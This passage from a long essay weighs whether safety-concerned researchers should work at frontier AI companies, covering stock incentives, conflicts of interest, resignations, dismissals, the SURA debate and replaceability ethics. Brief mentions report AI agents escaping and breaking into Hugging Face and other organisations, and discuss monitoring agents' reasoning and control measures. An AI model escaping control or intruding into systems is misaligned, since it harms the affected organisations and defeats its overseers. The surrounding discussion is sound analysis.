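Experiments in other fields make drift plausible. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a real injury case. One played the injured person and the other the defendant. Both predicted what the judge would award, then tried to negotiate a settlement. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading, predictions differed by about $18,500 and 28% failed to settle, compared with about $6,900 and 6% among pairs who learned their roles afterwards. Participants had an incentive to predict accurately, but knowing their side apparently affected how they read the evidence. The stakes were small and the roles lasted less than a day. An employee has far more money at stake and spends years among people on the same side, although she also has more time to notice her mistakes.

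In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman. Staff were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. It's impossible to tell from the signatures how many people signed because they trusted Altman, wanted to save the company, feared for their money, or didn't want to be among the few who refused.

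### How shares make leaving expensive

Frontier companies give employees much of their pay as restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise of one share, which "vests", or becomes the employee's, after they have stayed for a set time. Most of Anthropic's RSUs require four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

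Suppose an engineer receives 20,000 RSUs when she joins a company whose shares cost $80, and a quarter of the RSUs vest each year. The table shows what she would keep and what she would give up if she left, ignoring tax.

| Leaves after | Shares kept | Value given up at $80 a share | Value given up at $160 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5,000 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 2 years | 10,000 | $800,000 | $1.6 million |
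| 3 years | 15,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| 4 years | 20,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

If the share price doubles, leaving costs her twice as much, so her financial reason to stay is strongest when the company is doing well. The cost often doesn't fall to zero after four years, because many technology companies give new grants before the old ones run out. People call such arrangements "golden handcuffs". The shares she has already earned give her no reason to stay, since she keeps them either way, but they do give her a reason to hope the company succeeds.

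Some companies also make new staff wait before any shares vest. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, said the wait there was six months (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). OpenAI has told staff it will end its own six-month wait, which lowers the financial cost of leaving soon after joining.

The best evidence that unvested pay keeps people in their jobs comes from a study of chief executives. In *Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (2018), Jochem, Ladika and Sautner studied companies that let share options vest early to avoid an accounting charge. Afterwards, voluntary departures among their chief executives rose from 6% to 19% a year. Engineers may respond differently, but companies design engineers' pay as if they respond the same way.

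Employees who plan to give their money away can face the same pressure. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. If an employee quits before earning shares she had meant to donate, the charity loses the donation, so she may feel that staying is the generous choice.

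### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's RSUs used to depend on a listing as well as on years of service, which gave even long-serving employees a strong reason to wait. That reason ended when the company sold shares to the public at $83 on 18 November 2026 and trading began the next day.

Many Anthropic employees became rich, at least on paper. By the end of September, holders of options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, had gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026)). Options granted in 2024 let their holders buy shares for an average of $1.30 each. An administrator with 10,000 of these options would have had a gain of $817,000 at the listing price. That is more than four years' pay at $190,000, the top of the salary range for one such job.

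Anthropic employees can't sell all their shares at once. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the first sale (Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*). Former employees are on the same schedule, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so quitting doesn't let anyone sell sooner.

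Meanwhile, the share price can change sharply. The shares first traded at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 on 24 November (Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026)). Someone with 10,000 vested shares would have lost about $296,000 on paper in four trading days. An employee who argues for delaying a model can now calculate how much money she would lose if the share price fell.

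The listing could lead employees to leave, because those who have earned enough no longer need the job. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep employees committed to the mission. Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, but a candidate who wants the job can guess the expected answer. Whether many people will leave won't be clear before spring 2027, when many employees can first sell most of their shares.

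### Conflicts of interest in later work

Someone who moves from a frontier company to a regulator or evaluator brings knowledge that the new employer badly needs. She may also own shares in a company she has to judge. If she holds 5,000 shares worth $80 each and her report lowers the price by 10%, she loses $40,000.

US federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, with an exemption, usually up to $15,000, for publicly traded shares. An official with $800,000 of Anthropic shares would have to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of decisions about the company. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials from working on matters involving a former employer for a year. The listing will make it easier for former Anthropic staff to sell, although someone who joins the government before she is allowed to sell could be stuck with her shares.

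Selling the shares may not remove the bias. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore's *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) describes an experiment with 139 professional auditors, who were 30% more likely to approve a company's accounts when asked to imagine that the company had hired them than when asked to imagine working for an outside investor. No money depended on the answer. A former employee may still have friends at the company, hope to return, or have signed a non-disparagement agreement.

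Anthropic has accepted the general point in its own structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trust that can elect most of the company's board is meant to consist of financially disinterested trustees.

Conflicts of interest can affect people who never worked at a frontier company. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers should know about this connection, though it doesn't make the advice from 80,000 Hours wrong, and its review is often critical of frontier companies. Anthropic employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion of shares to charity, not counting the company's match. If much of that goes to AI safety groups, their budgets will also depend on Anthropic's share price.

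### Precautions

Expert 4 would favour taking a capabilities job to learn if the person takes precautions against drift, and oppose it otherwise. The main precaution is to stay friends with people who worry about AI risk and to keep reading new work about it. 80,000 Hours adds that at least some of these friends should have incomes that don't depend on the company's success, though large donations from its staff could make that harder. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s offer indirect support. When everyone else in a group gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, people often went along with it, but only about a quarter as often if one other person answered correctly. AI risk is much harder to judge than the length of a line, so a friend's dissent might help less, or the friend might be wrong.

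Expert 1 suggests that alignment researchers should spend part of their careers inside AI companies and part outside. Nobody has tested whether this keeps their judgement sound, but it would at least let them compare how people inside and outside the companies explain the same evidence.

There is better evidence for writing down the case against one's own side. In a later version of the injury-case experiment, the researchers told some pairs of participants about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own cases. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. An applicant could write down her view of the company's safety work before she receives an offer, and add the best objections to it every six months.

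An employee with savings can afford to leave if she changes her mind about working at the company. Someone who spends $6,000 a month needs $72,000 for a year without pay, and could save this fairly quickly on a frontier company's salary. If she takes on a mortgage that she can only pay with her whole salary, she may not be able to afford a job at a nonprofit even with good savings. Selling shares as they vest would also reduce her stake in the company, and a trading plan could save her from having to decide each time.

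She can also write down in advance what would make her leave. "I'll leave if safety gets worse" is too vague to help. A better condition might be "If my manager moves me to a team that builds training environments for agents, and I can't move back within three months, I'll resign." Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests of specific plans like this and found that such plans helped people do what they intended. Most of the tests involved easier things than resigning, such as exercising or keeping appointments. Giving a copy to a friend outside the company would make it harder for her to reinterpret the condition later.

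80,000 Hours also recommends regularly checking whether a role has changed and whether one could still leave. Steven Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2021) gives some reason to think that people wait too long. Thousands of volunteers who couldn't decide about a change, such as quitting a job, let a coin toss guide them. Six months later, those who had made a major change reported being happier than those who hadn't. The participants were self-selected and rated their own happiness, and the study didn't measure effects on AI risk. But for someone who has been unsure about her job for months, staying isn't necessarily the safe choice just because it requires no decision.

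## Should safety-minded people work inside frontier companies or stay out?

An employee who has kept her judgement and has enough savings to leave still has to decide whether she does more good inside the company. If frontier companies are going to build very capable AI anyway, it seems better that some of the builders are worried about its risks. But a company gains a lot from employing worried people, including a better reputation and a more reliable product, and both can help it develop AI faster.

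### What only staff can do

Suppose a university researcher writes a program that reads each command an AI agent is about to run and blocks the suspicious ones. She can publish it and test it on an open model. But only a frontier company's staff can connect it to the agents that work on the company's private code, decide who responds to its alarms at night, and persuade colleagues to put up with it when it blocks harmless work.

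Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that about ten employees who are concerned about misaligned AI could reduce the risk even at a company that is in a hurry and mostly unconcerned. They would have little computing power and little influence, so they would need measures that use few resources and hardly inconvenience anyone else. They could do more if researchers elsewhere had already worked out which of these measures are worth having.

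This argument applies even if the company is irresponsible. It may even be stronger for careless companies, because the tenth safety-minded employee at one of them probably adds more than the three-hundredth at Anthropic. But ten such employees would need their managers' permission for almost everything, and cheap measures may not be enough.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports both working inside and staying out. OpenAI's safety researchers did not stop its agents from escaping. But when METR investigated, it needed someone inside OpenAI who understood the systems and would explain them. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, says he was METR's main technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August, and OpenAI dismissed Korbak about five weeks later.

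### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of advanced AI. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that describes the character and conduct it wants from its model, Claude. He explained his decision and answered the main objections to it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

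He accepts much of what critics say about the industry. He thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in this. In his view, no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The existing plans depend on the problem turning out to be easy, or on getting AI systems to solve it while people struggle to check their work. He thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to try building it yet.

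One objection to Carlsmith's own job is that improving an AI's instructions won't help much if the main danger is an AI that ignores them. He gives this some weight, but replies that an AI could also cause a catastrophe while obeying badly chosen instructions, and that the instructions matter for other dangers too. For example, they could affect whether a model helps a president evade a court ruling.

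Another objection was that Anthropic does more harm than good by adding to the race. Carlsmith imagines the AI industry with and without Anthropic and feels worse about it without, although he is less sure than he would like to be. He also doesn't think the answer settles whether to work there. He knows people doing valuable safety work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall.

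Some critics think safety-minded people should concentrate on getting governments to restrain AI development, and can do this better from outside the companies. Carlsmith supports restraint, but points out that somebody has to use the time a pause provides to learn how to make AI safe. He adds that companies can promote restraint themselves by sharing evidence of danger and backing good regulation. A year later Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a very weak emergency brake, which suggests that a company may not take this opportunity.

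Carlsmith also worried about losing his freedom to speak. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval for public writing about his work there, but could write about anything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. Other applicants could ask for similar terms, though a company has more reason to grant them to a well-known writer than to a junior engineer. Carlsmith still expects some informal pressure, and says that if he couldn't write as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

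### Do safety teams lend a company legitimacy?

When a respected safety researcher joins a frontier company, people may take it as a sign that the company is trustworthy. An official might regulate it less strictly. An engineer might choose it over a government institute because people she admires work there, and then spend her time making pretraining cheaper.

The earlier estimates roughly suggest that an average researcher brings AGI forward by 1.3 hours, while an alignment researcher brings alignment forward by 6.6 hours. If bringing AGI forward by a month does as much harm as bringing alignment forward by a month does good, an alignment researcher's reputation would have to draw about five extra capabilities researchers into the industry before she did more harm than good. If the harm is three times as large, two would be enough. Most safety staff probably attract far fewer people, but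 somebody famous could attract more.

Carlsmith answered the charge that he was endorsing Anthropic by publishing his disagreements with it. He wrote that he was more worried about misalignment than most of its staff seemed to be, and that he wouldn't feel obliged to defend the company. This helps people who read his essay, but many more will hear only that someone well known for worrying about misalignment joined Anthropic.

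He has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic employs too much of the field's talent. This concentration could lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise Anthropic, and leave the whole field exposed if the company goes wrong. He accepts that joining makes the problem slightly worse, but thinks his particular work is worth it.

### Does safety work make the next model easier to ship?

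Critics also say that alignment work on current models helps companies sell them sooner. Suppose a company won't release an agent that deletes a user's files more than once in 10,000 tasks. Its safety team cuts the rate from ten in 10,000 to one, and the company releases the agent. If customers then give it 20 times as many tasks as the company's own staff did, it deletes files twice as often overall, even though each task is a tenth as likely to end that way. The company also earns money to train a stronger agent.

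*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarises the rest of this argument. Critics think these methods probably won't work on superintelligence, and that making today's models better behaved reduces the chance of a warning shot, an accident alarming enough to make people halt AI research. Defenders reply that the research teaches people a lot about alignment, and should at least let companies safely use systems a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could. Those systems could then help with alignment research.

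OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 fit the critics' account. It shelved the unreliable GPT-6.1 Astra, but soon began selling GPT-6.2 Astra. Unless OpenAI lowered its standards, whoever made the newer model more reliable helped it reach the market. Withholding that help would have kept the model off the market only if OpenAI had stuck to its standards. At a company that would have released the unreliable model anyway, the same work just prevents accidents. The argument against safety work is therefore strongest at companies that take bad test results seriously.

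Some critics conclude that no engineer should join a frontier company in any role. Halberstadt thinks the debate about current alignment methods should guide independent researchers, but not people deciding whether to accept a job. He argues that if a worried applicant declines, someone equally good who doesn't care about extinction will take the job, and that the worried applicant could at least steer the work towards methods that might still help with superintelligence.

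This is plausible for a popular junior job, but less so for a position the company struggles to fill. The advantage Halberstadt claims also depends on her having some say in what she studies. If her manager chooses every project, she and her less worried replacement might do almost the same work.

### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an open letter asking researchers who truly prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. He does not condemn those who stay, and agrees that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough, because the companies mainly want to make the next model easier to release. He compares their situation with his own past, when for years he told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would deal with them, because this let him continue the work he loved.

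Bengio rejects the argument that the United States must build advanced AI before China does, and the similar argument each company makes about its rivals. He says none of them is prepared to build it safely. Employees who stay can accept this and still doubt that resigning would help, since their companies may keep racing without them.

Bengio answers that people trying to build safer AI elsewhere lack time and staff. He runs one of those efforts, LawZero, so he is recruiting as well as giving moral advice. The $200 million that Canada and Germany have committed would pay 80 researchers $500,000 a year for five years, leaving nothing for computing power. Most people who followed his advice would have to find work somewhere else, and how much good they did would depend on where they went.

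### Resignations and dismissals in autumn 2026

Safety researchers had left frontier companies in protest before, but no earlier departure drew as much attention as Jacob Coxon's. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks.

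Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September 2026 he announced his resignation on social media, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing to beat their rivals because they believed none would be as responsible. The post had 140 million views by the next day, according to Alberto Romero's *The Singularity Paradox*.

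Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more worried they were. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* describes similar posts by OpenAI staff that week. Mikita Balesni also put the chance above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

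Someone can consistently believe this and stay, because she might think her company would take the same risks without her, but with fewer precautions. But people can also tell themselves the company would be worse without them because they want to keep their jobs. Coxon described a mood close to resignation at Anthropic, where people accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

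On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal* on what led to the dismissals. In September an article had described a new OpenAI design that improves performance but makes a model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on the app Signal. The company suspected them of passing design details to an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages.

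The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October, and the company replied the next day. The table draws on Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
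|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Korbak blames his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning; Balesni says they put safety above the company's near-term interests | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; raising concerns had nothing to do with it |
| What explanation did they get? | Korbak says OpenAI told him only that it was about how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing | It keeps employment matters private, but says the breach went beyond what their letter describes |
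| Did they leak secrets? | They deny breaking any rules; the letter says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material | They mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures |
| What happens to work with outsiders? | Korbak feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR | It was finalising contracts with outside assessors |

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less critical. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI was angry about the leak and fired people close to the problem to make a point. OpenAI later signed an agreement with METR, so Korbak's particular fear has not come true.

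Even if the dismissals were fair, they could discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators. Employees need to know what they may tell evaluators, and Korbak says he never learned which conversation led to his dismissal. OpenAI says it forgives mistakes made in good faith, but clear written rules about what staff may share would reassure them more.

Around the same time, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Robinson complains that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague who had experience keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe, and he wants companies to hire such people. He also says that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models behave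 well when nobody is watching.

According to Mowshowitz, Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction. That makes his criticism harder to dismiss as the view of someone who joined OpenAI expecting disaster. Joshua Achiam, who still works there, said the core of the criticism was correct. Mowshowitz thinks the measures Robinson wants would be a big improvement but not enough for superintelligence.

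### The dispute over SURA

As more people called on staff to quit, Alexander argued against the idea in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He defines it as the view that companies and countries that take alignment seriously must stop developing frontier AI even if others continue, and that their worried employees should quit. On this view, safety staff should quit too, even if they consider their company better than its rivals.

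According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He thinks much then depends on Plan C, in which companies that care about alignment stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. If most worried employees quit and those companies stop, he argues, there may be nobody left to carry it out.

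Whether worried staff should quit depends on how much their departure would raise the chance of a global pause, and how much it would raise the risk of catastrophe without one. As a made-up example, suppose that if they stay, there is a 10% chance of a pause, and the risk is 5% with a pause and 30% without. The overall risk is then 27.5%. If their quitting raises the risk without a pause to 36%, it lowers the overall risk only if it also raises the chance of a pause to more than 27%. If it raises the risk without a pause only to 32%, a 17% chance of a pause is enough.

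Alexander thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. He based this on his overall estimate of a 25% chance of disaster, reasoning that a good plan would cut the risk to a little less than half that, and didn't separately assess whether the alignment methods would work. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong found it extremely wild to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

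Mowshowitz agrees that preparing for a failed pause is wise, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks people clearly help the case for a pause when they quit and raise the alarm, and that a reasonable number of departures probably helps Plan C too. He also denies that most safety-minded people want everyone to leave. The first few resignations may attract a lot of publicity while leaving most of the safety staff in place, but the hundredth would probably attract less, and by then a company might have nobody left who could run its monitoring.

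In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He says, with only medium confidence, that it is in practice the same as a nationalist plan to win the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys build something dangerous as fast as they can, to gain time before the bad guys catch up. Romero describes how such reasoning spreads: OpenAI's purpose was to keep DeepMind from winning, and Anthropic's was to keep OpenAI from winning.

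Plan C's supporters can reply that some companies are more careful than others. But an employee who stays for this reason should have evidence of her company's greater care that would also persuade someone at a rival company.

### Between silence and resignation

An employee who disagrees with her company can start by objecting internally, while decisions are still easy to change. She can also refuse a task. Managers may then give her less important work, which reduces her influence, rather than attract attention by firing her. Halberstadt suggests announcing red lines publicly before joining, because this makes it easier to act on them later. He thinks resigning over a broken red line, especially alongside colleagues, has far more influence than turning down the job.

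**Open letters.** Staff can also act together while keeping their jobs. In late July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication, and the total soon passed 1,300. He stresses that the letter asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how large the risks were. A letter demanding an immediate pause would have committed its signatories to more, but far fewer people would probably have signed.

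A later Astral Codex Ten post argues for labour organisation, which a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports. US law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions, even without a recognised union. A company may not fire them for organising or for striking over those conditions, but it can hire replacements during a strike.

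Many safety demands also concern working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers or enough staff for a safety team. Automated AI research would threaten the researchers' own jobs, so even colleagues who aren't worried about extinction might join in. Staff would lose the legal protection if their demands were purely political, but Alexander thinks companies would hesitate to fire dozens of top researchers at once. US labour law generally doesn't protect supervisors and managers, which is a gap in his plan because they include some of the people a company would least like to lose.

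Organised staff could also weaken the excuse that a rival will build a risky system first. Alexander's example is a looped transformer, a design that runs through the same layers repeatedly, so more of its reasoning may happen where people can't read it. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build one before Anthropic did, staff at both companies could agree to refuse. Alexander admits that such a deal might be only borderline legal, and that Meta or DeepSeek could still build one.

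His plan fits badly with Halberstadt's claim that companies can easily replace anyone who declines a job, since staff who are easy to replace would have little power in a strike. But if researchers are as hard to replace as Alexander says, turning down a job also slows the company. Both could be right if a company can replace one person within a few months but not 50 people in a week, which would make acting together much more effective than acting alone.

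Sterri and Skjelbred argue in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that the most effective route to human survival may be worker movements that press companies or governments to restrict powerful AI, at least temporarily. People who resign can still campaign for such restrictions, but they can no longer strike.

An employee who wants to disclose wrongdoing should first talk to a lawyer, using her own phone or computer. Alexander recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives legal advice to technology workers. He warns that companies may check how often each employee opened a leaked document, since someone agonising over it will probably read it more than most. People also commonly make the mistake of complaining internally and then leaking the same complaint, which makes the source easy to guess. An employee who may later need to go outside the company should therefore get legal advice before she first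 objects.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives some protection to staff who assess or manage severe risks, if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not give them a general right to tell journalists or outside researchers. A lawyer can also help an employee who has decided to leave. The employee might offer to stay if the company makes a specific change, or plan how to announce the departure so that people notice it.

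### What has staff pressure changed?

Staff pressure can work quickly. In 2023, OpenAI staff signed a letter threatening to leave en masse unless Sam Altman returned, and the board gave in within days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them. But the staff used their power to reinstate a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted, and Transformer noted that several of the company's best-known safety advocates did not appear to have signed.

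Google's Project Maven is a better precedent for people who want restraint. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against this Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew it, and a senior executive reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. That is good evidence that the protest caused the decision. However, other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

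Companies' actions in 2026 are harder to credit to their staff because so much happened at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", but its request was to the government, so they gave up nothing by agreeing. Nolan says the companies paused some training partly in response to growing concern among staff and others. But the companies were also investigating models that had broken into other organisations, which was reason enough to pause.

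Coxon's resignation caused some of the statements that followed it, since Hubinger and Marks were replying to him directly. Its effect on company policy is less clear. Five days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for the industry to slow down. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Amodei attributed his increased worry to the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help. He may have left out the resignation to avoid crediting an employee who had just quit. But his title echoes the July letter, so the letter may have influenced him more than the resignation did.

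Earlier resignations drew less public reaction than Coxon's. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over similar fears, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in early 2026. Coxon's resignation may have drawn more because of the Hugging Face attack, a major mathematical result by an AI, or how capable the models had become. A guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* thought the warnings had combined with public anger about data centres. Mowshowitz, in *The Curve Bends You*, credits the attack, Coxon and other events together. A researcher who resigns when less is happening in AI therefore can't count on as much attention as Coxon got.

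In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks pressure on these companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. He argues that many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that leaders fear losing employees who decide they work for the bad guys. This is a convincing reason for companies to listen to employees. But his claim about what pressure has achieved also covers journalists and outside campaigners, so it doesn't show how much employees achieved themselves.

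There is no clear sign yet that any of this pressure has slowed AI development. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Amodei had called for a slower pace less than two months before that report, so the comparison might not have captured a slowdown that began in September.

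## Is it wrong to take a harmful job in order to do more good?

Many people who stay at frontier companies believe that someone less careful would do the work if they left. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this belief can justify a harmful job even when it is true, often using examples from weapons research.

### George's job offer

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who has small children and is struggling to find work. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a rival without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

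A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, will tell George to accept, since his family would have an income and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, not just for what they could have prevented. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what he lives by. Williams argued that if George has to drop it whenever somebody else's plans make that useful, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and he loses his integrity.

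Williams did not think integrity always decides the matter. In another of his examples, a captain whose soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives offers to free 19 if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but he objected to any theory that makes the answer look easy.

Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). He argued that people can examine a moral feeling and decide that it doesn't fit their other beliefs. An atheist who feels guilty about missing church can ignore the feeling without losing his integrity. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think an admirable trait had too strong a hold on him. But if Jim refused in order to protect his integrity, Glover would think he was putting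 his own virtue above 19 lives.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George. But he thinks integrity counts against a job only if the person has a deep commitment against it that does not rest on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, which MacAskill considers an act of great integrity. Similarly, an engineer who avoids frontier companies only because they increase risk could join one with integrity if she became convinced that her joining would reduce it. MacAskill's reply doesn't apply to an engineer who is committed to never helping build frontier AI systems, because her commitment doesn't rest on a mistake of this kind.

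The example depends on the keen rival. If the laboratory would otherwise leave the job empty, most consequentialists would tell George to refuse too.

### MacAskill's argument from replaceability

MacAskill's paper is about people who take a well-paid but controversial job in order to give money away. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could become an engineer at a petrochemical company. The argument has five steps:

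1. Many qualified people want the job, so if Sophie declines, someone else will take it.
2. That person would cause at least as much pollution as she would.
3. So nobody is worse off if she takes the job.
4. She would give much of her pay to good charities, which her replacement almost certainly would not.
5. So some people are better off if she takes the job and nobody is worse off. The people most at risk from climate change would themselves want her to take it.

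MacAskill concludes that Sophie has more altruistic reason to take this job than a harmless one that pays much less. He does not say she has a duty to take it, nor does he defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

Step 3 is easiest to defend when the same people suffer whoever does the job. A trader who speculates on wheat might harm different people from those her replacement would have harmed, so some could complain that she made them worse off. The risk of human extinction from AI is more like the harm from carbon dioxide emissions, because everyone faces it whoever trains the model.

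The argument fails if steps 1 and 2 are false. Suppose a pretraining engineer does 100 units of harm by speeding AI up, then does 60 units of good in safety work using what she learned. If the company would have left her job empty, she does 40 units more harm than good. If a replacement would have done 80 units of harm, she adds only 20, and does three times as much good. If a keener replacement would have done 110, she reduces the harm by taking the job, even before she does any safety work. A consequentialist could therefore call the same job wrong or admirable depending on who, if anyone, would otherwise have taken it.

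People rarely know who that is. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, warned in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that anyone who claims to have little effect because of replaceability needs a much more detailed analysis. Todd (2012) had already argued in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that such an analysis has to follow the whole chain of replacements.

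The argument also reduces the credit people can take for good jobs. If Sophie saves ten lives a week as a charity doctor and her replacement would save nine, she saves only one extra life a week. If an alignment researcher excuses any harm she does by saying that someone else would have done it, she has to discount the benefits of her research in the same way.

MacAskill's strongest real example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied the Nazi army. He used the money to save 1,200 of his Jewish workers and deliberately ran the factories inefficiently. A worried pretraining engineer who copied him by working slowly would find it hard to also win influence over the company. Expert 10 in the 80,000 Hours survey advises employees to spend at least 95% of their time doing their jobs well, because people take criticism far more seriously when it comes from a high performer. Glover adds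 that someone who deceives people at work every day will find it difficult to stay honest elsewhere.

### Glover on making no difference

Glover's paper examines two excuses that people often confuse: that their contribution is too small to matter, and that somebody else would do the same thing anyway.

Glover uses an example to answer the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who enter a village at lunchtime and each steal the plate of one of the 100 villagers. Each plate holds 100 beans. A week later the bandits feel guilty about stealing whole lunches, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody notices the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer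 who brings AGI forward by an hour or so can't treat her effect as zero just because nobody would notice an hour.

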